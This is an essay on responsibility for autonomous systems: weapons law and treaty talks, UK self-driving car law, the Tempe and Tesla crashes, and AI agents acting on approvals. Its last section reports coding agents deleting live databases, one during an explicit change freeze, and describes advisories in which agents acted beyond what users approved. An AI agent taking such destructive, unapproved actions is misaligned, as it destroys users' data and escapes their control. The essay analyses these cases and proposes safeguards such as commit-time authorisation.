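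Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we stop blaming for their children's actions once the children have left their care. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control fully but is too immature to bear full responsibility. He does not deny that an army could make the commander take the blame, but he argues that this would be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets.

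The argument for a responsibility gap covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because the gap can appear only when everyone has behaved reasonably and the weapon still does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to massacre a village is a murderer, whatever the machine computes on the way. Programmers who hide a known fault are also to blame.

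### Blaming the decision to deploy

The obvious reply is to trace the commander's responsibility back to the decision to send the aircraft. The commander could not control the bombing when it happened, but did control that earlier decision and knew that the aircraft might choose badly. On the looser of the two views of foresight, that general knowledge is enough for blame. We already reason this way about a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer but chose to drink before driving.

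Unlike drinking before driving, sending an autonomous weapon may not be wrong. Suppose that the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in one attack out of 1,000, and that human crews do so in one out of 500. A commander who knows these figures uses the weapon for 1,000 attacks, and it kills one family. Human crews would probably have killed two. Tracing responsibility back to the commander's earlier choice therefore leads to a decision that deserves no blame.

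The family's death could be seen as an accident, like a death caused by an artillery shell that a gust of wind carries off course. We regret such accidents and may owe compensation, but we do not look for a culprit. On this view there is no responsibility gap, because blame never seemed fitting. This works for the misidentified vehicle. It is less convincing for the soldiers who had surrendered, because the aircraft detected the surrender and attacked them anyway. Much of the dispute depends on whether a machine's selection of a victim is more like a gust of wind or a pilot's decision.

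Responsibility is also harder to assign when several earlier choices contribute to an accident. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile and the battery's human crew decided to fire. The British board of inquiry listed many contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules of engagement, the battery's lack of contact with headquarters and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. Each of the earlier choices behind such an event might have been harmless without the others. Many people may then each bear a small share of the blame, which relatives may find little different from nobody being to blame.

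### What a commander has to know

Military law already holds commanders responsible for some acts they did not order. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must also have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation and prosecution.

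Applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons is attractive because the doctrine does not require the commander to have chosen the target. But it holds one person responsible for failing to deal with another's crime, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. A court could not simply treat the weapon as a subordinate, so legislators would have to write a new offence, perhaps of failing to supervise an autonomous weapon.

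The knowledge requirement would remain a problem even then. Knowing that a type of weapon sometimes fails is different from knowing that this one is about to attack people who have surrendered. The requirement becomes easier to meet after the first incident. An officer who has read that the aircraft bombed prisoners on Monday, and sends it out unchanged on Tuesday, has the kind of warning the law requires. That warning comes too late to protect the first victims.

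Distance also makes it harder to prove that a commander did too little. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a commander in another country could do. A commander can do even less about a weapon that has flown out of radio range, but usually knows in advance that contact may fail, and one reasonable measure is to send the weapon only if there is some way of stopping it.

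### Accepting the blame beforehand

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens accept Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for every act in war, but think he overlooked a candidate. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), they propose that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever the weapons do. Accepting what they call "blank check" responsibility would be a condition of holding a prestigious office, and it would apply even if only the agreement connected the officer to the killing.

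The proposal has practical merit because a general who expected to stand trial for every wrongful attack would probably insist on careful tests and narrow missions. It also meets part of Sparrow's concern. He bases his premise on respect for the enemy, and thinks their lives are valuable enough that someone should accept responsibility for ending them.

People can change some moral facts just by speaking, as a homeowner does by letting a neighbour cross the lawn. In *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener denies that a commander can become liable to blame and punishment for a weapon's acts in this way. The idea does seem odd. A mother who offers to take the blame for her son's burglary does not become guilty of it. Likewise, punishing a commander who took every reasonable care would punish an innocent person, even if the commander had signed to accept responsibility.

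Kiener thinks that people can instead take on a duty to answer, either before or after the harm. A commander who takes it on owes the victims an account of what happened and why, and perhaps an apology, without deserving punishment. His version is more modest and easier to defend, but it leaves part of the original gap open, because people who want someone to blame for the bombing of the prisoners would get an explanation from a person who, by assumption, did nothing wrong.

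Compensating victims is easier to arrange than assigning blame, because legislators can decide who must pay without that party's consent. Some have begun to do this for self-driving cars.

### Denying that there is a gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that being in command can itself make a superior morally responsible. A general who orders a platoon to take a bridge does not choose where each soldier aims, yet we do not conclude that the general lacks control over the attack. It would be strange if replacing the soldiers with machines removed that control.

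However, Himmelreich needs command to involve more than the power to prevent something. The commander could have prevented the bombing of the prisoners by keeping the aircraft on the ground, but the minister who paid for the aircraft could also have prevented it by refusing to fund it, and we do not usually hold ministers responsible for particular killings. Even if command does involve more, Himmelreich has answered only the objection about control. A commander who could not have foreseen that the aircraft would attack people who had surrendered may still have an excuse.

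Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), describing moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new kinds of entity, including machines. When a weapon kills wrongly, people can condemn what it did, demand reasons, withdraw it and retrain it, much as they protest against human wrongdoers and try to change them. This accurately describes some of what holding people responsible involves. But retraining a machine resembles repairing it more than blaming it, since the machine can't lose standing or feel regret. The widow of a prisoner killed by such a weapon could reasonably say that the army had fixed its equipment but nobody had yet answered for his death.

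Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter. The first challenge is strong, because most realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons include a hasty test, a vague order or an ignored warning, and the people responsible for those failures can be blamed. A case with no such failures may look like an accident.

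His second challenge is aimed partly at Sparrow's claim that war is unjust unless someone is responsible for each death. Nobody seems to be to blame when a well-maintained shell goes astray, yet few people conclude that artillery is impermissible. Sparrow's defenders can reply that respect for the enemy requires more when a system selects a person as its target than when a shell lands in the wrong place. That is plausible, but the objection then depends on how the weapon selects people, and the absence of anyone to blame would be a symptom of that problem.

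John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which every option does serious moral harm, such as choosing which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Even someone who chooses as well as anyone could may feel guilty for years. Danaher argues that delegating some of these choices to machines can spare people that guilt, and that the resulting reduction in responsibility can be a benefit.

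War is a poor place to test this idea. A commander who decides how many civilian deaths an attack may risk faces something like a tragic choice, but that burden may also make commanders hesitate, and an army that relieved them of it might attack more often. The responsibility gap benefits the people with the weapons and harms the people under attack. Danaher's case is stronger where the people affected could agree beforehand to let a machine decide, as hospital patients perhaps could.

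The replies seem to defeat the argument as a proof that all autonomous weapons are impermissible, but they do not remove every gap in responsibility. A well-tested weapon with a reasonable commander might still do something that nobody meaningfully authorised. This becomes more likely as its orders become broader. A weapon sent to search a whole country for a month will encounter far more situations that its commander never considered than one sent to search a single valley for an hour.

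### An hour and a line on the map

The US Defense Department's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, imposes limits of this kind. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies to weapons with a human out of the loop, among others, but expressly excludes mines.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. In effect, the policy allows an officer to exercise judgement beforehand and then leave the machine to act.

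To keep the act close to that judgement, the 2023 text requires a system to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version had the same rule for time but did not mention geography.

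Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars in one valley between 2 and 3 p.m. If it has found none by 3 p.m., or if the only radar is beyond the ridge, the drone must abandon the attack or request new authorisation. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot send a request, so it must abandon the attack. That makes the rule stricter than the mines protocol, under which a mine may remain active for weeks after anyone last considered it. The rule also makes drones less useful to armies, which want autonomy partly so that drones can keep fighting when jamming cuts them off.

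Limits on time and place account for only some of the changes that matter. If a ceasefire began at 2.20, or the radar's crew parked beside a field hospital at 2.30, the drone would still be in the right valley at the right time. A human pilot who heard about the ceasefire would know that the commander no longer wanted the attack. The directive's reference to intentions covers such cases in principle, but someone still has to turn those intentions into conditions the drone can check, and keep a communications channel open for cases the conditions miss.

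Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must normally review these weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, it binds American forces only for as long as the department keeps it, and it does not bind other countries.

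### Twelve years of talks and two more

Diplomats have tried to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the mines protocol. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

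The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting that month, records the group's Dutch chair outlining what the members agreed. International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and their use requires control and human judgement so that it complies with that law. States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The members also agreed on measures concerning responsibility and accountability.

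The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This wording was a late change, as the experts' December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still required a "functionally integrated combination". The lawyer Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that under the looser wording it may be impossible to tell in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a separate program may assess it and any of several weapons may fire. A commander might then authorise an attack without knowing which machines would take part in it.

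Delegations agreed on the text but disagreed about its effect. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and deletions, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

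Support for a treaty nevertheless grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the figure at more than 70 a year later. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

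The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. It adopted neither plan in full. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument, and that states will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when they have finished drafting it.

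| Position | States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding treaty now | The seven sponsors, with 98 states in favour or open to it by one campaign group's count | Existing law did not anticipate machines that select targets |
| Voluntary norms | United States | Prefers non-binding rules to treaty prohibitions |
| No new restrictions | Russia | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own forms of human control |

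Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent hours of the final night on a few words. In September, China and the United Kingdom had both welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that others could accept, but neither called for a treaty in its statement.

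Russia's delegate said in September that human control is important for complying with the law, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. The second claim resembles the example of the weapon that makes half as many mistakes as human crews. If the figures were right, a ban would lead to more deaths. But an army that decides for itself how much control is enough also decides how broad its orders can be, and the people its weapons might kill have no way to check.

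The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that nations had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and campaigners feared that the technology would advance faster than the diplomacy. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

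Farge reports that some observers and former officers want governments to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this with land mines. Many thought the amended protocol of 1996 too weak, and within about 20 months they had negotiated and signed the Ottawa ban without needing everyone's consent. More than 150 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and they would be the hardest to bring into a treaty on autonomous weapons.

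## Self-driving cars

A government that controls access to the roads can decide who will be responsible for a self-driving car before the car hurts anyone. The UK Parliament did this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The driver of an ordinary car is legally responsible for how it moves, which makes little sense when software steers and brakes. The Act therefore shifts this responsibility to a company but leaves many other duties with the person in the driving seat.

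A car qualifies as self-driving only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, it must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Systems that steer and brake but need a person to keep watch fail the test, and their drivers stay responsible throughout.

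The transport secretary authorises each car, or type of car, for particular places and circumstances, such as motorways in good weather. Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically a manufacturer or software company, which is responsible for how the car drives. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and will appear in a public register.

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey and need a person who can take over. While the system is on, that person is the user-in-charge, who is in the car and able to control it but is not doing so. Other cars will need no user-in-charge and may carry only passengers or travel empty. A licensed operator must then detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare this role to that of a bus operator,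 who has to know where the vehicles are and keep them maintained and insured.

### One journey to work

Suppose that a woman drives to work with her young son in the back. Her car has a system authorised for motorways.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | She drives to the motorway | She does |
| 8.10 | She engages the system and becomes the user-in-charge | The self-driving entity |
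| 8.20 | The car does 60 mph where roadworks have cut the limit to 50 | The self-driving entity |
| 8.30 | The car issues a transition demand, telling her to take over before her exit | The self-driving entity, until her time to respond runs out |
| 8.31 | Her time runs out, she has not responded, and the car stops in a traffic lane | She does, unless the car failed to handle the situation as its authorisation required |

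At 8.20 the car has committed what the Act calls a traffic infraction, meaning something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The transport secretary can fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". The car's authorisation may also be suspended or withdrawn. Whoever decides whether there was an infraction must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. Nobody therefore has to find a guilty mind in a machine, which is the difficulty with command responsibility for weapons.

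The woman has committed no speeding offence. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on prosecutions, protects the user-in-charge from offences arising from how the car drives. But she would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and the best evidence is likely to be data from the car, which the company may hold.

Her protection continues while the transition demand is running. This period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, though the Act doesn't set a number of seconds, and she must be able to perceive the demand even if she has a disability. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when time is up, and deal safely with the situation if she never responds. If she didn't respond and the car swerved into a lorry, in breach of that last requirement, she would keep her immunity. She would need only enough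 evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

She might instead take the wheel at 8.30 and hit a van half a second later because the car was already too close. The Act protects her here too, if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

She keeps many duties throughout. She has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy, secure any load and make sure her son wears his seatbelt. She must stay awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, and she may not use her mobile phone. She is also responsible for tolls, and for where the car is left if she chooses to get out. If she climbs into the back to comfort her son, she commits a new offence of using a car with nobody in a position to control it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone while she is in the back.

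She commits another new offence if she engages the system when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition makes this dangerous. This resembles tracing, because her guilt depends on what she should have noticed earlier, at 8.10, when she still had a choice.

The woman can revoke her own authorisation at any time by taking the wheel, unlike the owner of a spring gun. The government's authorisation is more likely to end without her knowledge. Suppose the transport secretary suspends it at 8.15 because other cars of the same type have been running red lights. The suspension takes effect when the company receives notice, but the woman keeps her immunity as long as she could not reasonably be expected to have heard about it. Agency law similarly protects people who rely on an authority before they learn that it has ended.

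The company's managers can also face prison, though not for the speeding itself. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information that the rules require, is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The company must name an individual who is responsible for the information, and that person is also guilty of the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions.

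### Paying the injured

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs most compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people injured, who do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Ordinary motor insurance pays the victims of a careless driver but does not have to cover the driver's own injuries. Under the 2018 Act, a single policy must cover both, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains. If the car hit a bridge on the way to work, the woman could claim along with her son. She could not claim if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Her policy could also exclude her injuries if they happened because she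 had not installed an update she knew was critical to safety.

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles listed as automated. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the Act let the transport secretary decide which vehicles to list. Someone injured by an unlisted car would normally have to show that its driver was negligent or that the car was defective.

### A law still waiting for its cars

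The woman's journey could not yet take place because the whole system of authorisation is not yet in force, according to the revised text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 12 June 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) and said that Parliament would receive the final version in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year. Until the system is in force, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity that comes with that role.

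Some parts of the Act already apply. Tampering with a car's software is an offence, and from 7 January 2027 regulations will restrict how companies market cars that are not authorised, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. A permit scheme for automated passenger services opened on 15 May 2026. The government grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges TfL to demand clear safety plans before consenting. The committee had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers who are assaulted or fall ill in a driverless car.

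Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but not under the new scheme. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars have ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. At that point no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

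### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down. Investigators concluded that her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages.

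The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. To reduce false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. The company had also set the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

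The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Many people regard the case as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in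 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although automation was partly why they were unprepared.

The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have braked, and the safety board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It doesn't seem unfair to blame her for looking away, but it was unfair that the criminal case went no further than her. People are known to lose concentration when they supervise a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had done little to prevent this.

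The British Act would not have protected Vasquez. She was supposed to monitor the road and intervene at once if needed, so the car was not travelling autonomously as the Act defines it, and she would have counted as an ordinary driver. The same is true of the drivers in London today. Once authorised cars arrive, the immunity should remove most of the crumple zone, but some of it will remain in the transition demand. A person who has not been driving must then take over at short notice, perhaps because something has gone wrong, as the pilots of Flight 447 had to. How fair this is will depend on how long regulators give people to respond.

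### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American civil case, the manufacturer bore part of the blame. Kuai Keji's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek, summarises the case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

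Tesla blamed McGee alone because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's braking. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was unsuitable for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

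A civil jury can divide fault in this way, whereas the criminal court in Arizona had only one defendant. Punitive damages also express condemnation, unlike an insurer's payment under the 2018 Act. But the victims waited more than six years for a verdict, and the case is not over. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They said that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law. If that limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

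British law would also have treated McGee as the driver, since Autopilot required him to watch the road. The Act addresses cases like his mainly by stopping companies from confusing drivers. Once the marketing rules apply, it will be an offence to promote a driver-assistance system to the public in a way that could make people think they need not pay attention.

### Responsibility without blame

Suppose an authorised car kills a cyclist. The person inside did everything the law required, and so did the company, which had tested the car thoroughly and reported the results honestly. The insurer compensates the cyclist's family, and the government may order changes to the software. Official inspectors can investigate, but the Act says their role does not include establishing blame. The Department for Transport explains that this lets them report neutrally, as air accident investigators do, to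 prevent further deaths.

The family would therefore know who pays and who has to fix the car, and might get a full account of what happened. This resembles the duty to answer that Kiener proposed for commanders, although much of the account would come from civil servants rather than the company. The family might still feel that somebody ought to be to blame, and the Act does not address that. The case could be a responsibility gap of the kind philosophers have described for weapons, or simply an accident.

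Refusing to authorise self-driving cars could lead to more deaths if the cars are as safe as careful human drivers and replace many who are not careful. In that case, the minister who authorised them seems less to blame, even though an "acceptably low" risk across millions of journeys means that some people will probably die. The decision looks much like the commander's choice of the weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

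The company has agreed to answer for driving that may not be its fault. This resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens wanted officers to sign, but it is easier to defend because the company risks fines and the loss of its authorisation, not a criminal conviction for something it could not have prevented. The heavy criminal penalties apply only if people did something wrong earlier, for instance by hiding test results that showed the car could not detect cyclists at dusk.

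### Systems that nobody licenses

Much of the British scheme depends on licensing, and most AI systems do not need a licence before they act. The register identifies a solvent company before anything goes wrong, and the authorisation limits where the car may drive itself. Regulators can also compare the car with a competent human driver and apply detailed traffic law, but software that negotiates a contract or answers someone's email has no equivalent of the Highway Code.

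Without such a scheme, a system's acts may count as the user's by default, as they do under the UN's model law on automated contracts. The British Act instead moves responsibility for driving away from the user. The difference is partly justified, because a business can choose its trading software and set limits on it, while a motorist has almost no say in how a car changes lanes. But many people who use AI agents are closer to the motorist in how little they control what the system does.

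A supplier could promise in its contract to take responsibility for what its agent does within stated limits, and an insurer could back the promise. That would help the customer, but the contract would not normally give rights to a stranger the agent harmed, and it could not protect the customer from prosecution. Only legislators can do that, but they could name a responsible company and require insurance without approving every product in advance.

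The transition demand is easier to copy because it is partly a matter of design. Any system that may need a person's help can be designed to alert them in a way they will notice, give them enough time to respond, and do something safe if they don't. This is often simpler for software than for a car, since a payment can usually wait a few hours, while a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident.

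## Software agents that act on stored approvals

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. At about 11 p.m. the agent deleted the database of another of his sites, the teaching platform DataTalks.Club. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev explained in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his blog alexeyondata, that he had let the agent run the command that deleted it.

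The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed there. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had put the new website in the same setup as the teaching platform, against Claude's advice. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. The new state file was empty, so Terraform began to create everything again.

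Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the old state file, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev let it go ahead, believing that the state file listed only duplicates. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

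It is hard to say whether Grigorev had authorised the deletion. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, he says he had told the agent not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. That instruction put the deletion far outside the agent's scope. But the agent ran exactly the command he had accepted. The list had changed before he accepted, so asking him again would probably have produced the same answer. He needed to see which resources the command would delete.

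Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," and told Rootly that he did not blame Claude. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but several of his other choices contributed. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, combined two projects and never fully tested his backups. Tracing responsibility back to these earlier choices supports his verdict. Still, he points out that he would not have unpacked the old file into that folder himself. A human contractor who did so without mentioning it would share the blame.

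When a coding agent deleted the database of the car-rental software company PocketOS in April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" at the AI and cloud companies, Tom's Hardware reports. He had a better case for blaming others than Grigorev would have had. Abdelwahab writes on the blog of Railway, the cloud company, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it did so while trying to fix something unrelated. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by a program took effect immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane got the data back and Railway now applies the delay to both kinds of deletion.

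An explicit ban does not always stop an agent either. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025).

### Between the check and the act

Programmers have long known about a flaw called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks a fact but acts on it after the fact has changed. Agents make this more likely because they may spend minutes or days planning, using tools and waiting between a person's approval and the approved action.

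In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes an example trading agent. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority, and it approves an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which creates version 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will still place the order. A safer program compares the version numbers just before placing the order and rejects it because they differ.

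In this example, the limit might fall because markets have become so turbulent that earlier tests of the agent no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the agent or the trading policy. Shajari has tried the method only with a simulated broker, but the example shows how an approval can lapse without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

The version check also avoids the problem of notice in agency law, because the system that places the order can refuse it even if the agent does not know that anything has changed.

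### Approvals that did not cover the act

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all 17 flaws.

In five of the advisories, an approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed. In one, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version under the old approval. In another, the owner tightened the policy while an action was waiting in a queue, and the agent still performed the action.

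In the other twelve cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the agent did. One product showed the user a command but hid some of the instructions that came with it. Another treated an approval to transfer files on one machine as valid for a different machine. Checking whether the user had withdrawn these approvals would not have helped, because the user had never approved what the agent did.

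The split between twelve and five does not show how common each problem is. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro excluded several other kinds of flaw, such as acts an agent performed without any approval.

To prevent both problems, Santos-Grueiro proposes "commit-time authorisation", which means checking an approval when the act takes effect. The check covers up to five conditions, which the manager's Friday payment can illustrate.

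| Condition | What must hold at execution | In the Friday payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A current approval covers this exact act | The manager has not cancelled the order |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The invoice is the version that the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Any earlier step that the act depends on is complete | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
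| Binding | The act matches the approved one in every detail | The agent is paying $10,000 to the right supplier |
| Eligibility | The route by which the agent is acting is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

Every act needs a grant and a binding. The person or organisation that sets the policy decides whether the other three conditions apply.

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves an invoice, the supplier revises it, and the manager approves the revised version but then withdraws that approval. A poorly designed program might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current invoice. The first approval is still in force and the second matches the invoice, so both checks pass and the program pays an invoice that nobody currently approves. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in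 cases built to test for it, but the error shows why checking the conditions separately can be unsafe.

The software also has to check the approval and act on it in one indivisible step. In one experiment, programs that rechecked the approval shortly before acting caught withdrawals made before the recheck but missed every one made after it.

This is harder to arrange when one company records the approval and another performs the act. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permission that the agent can use once, for one exact act, before it expires. Withdrawing the original approval does not cancel a reservation already issued, so a short gap remains in which the agent can still act. The longest reservations in the tests lasted ten seconds. The bank's rule that a cancellation must arrive in time for the bank to act on it leaves a similar gap.

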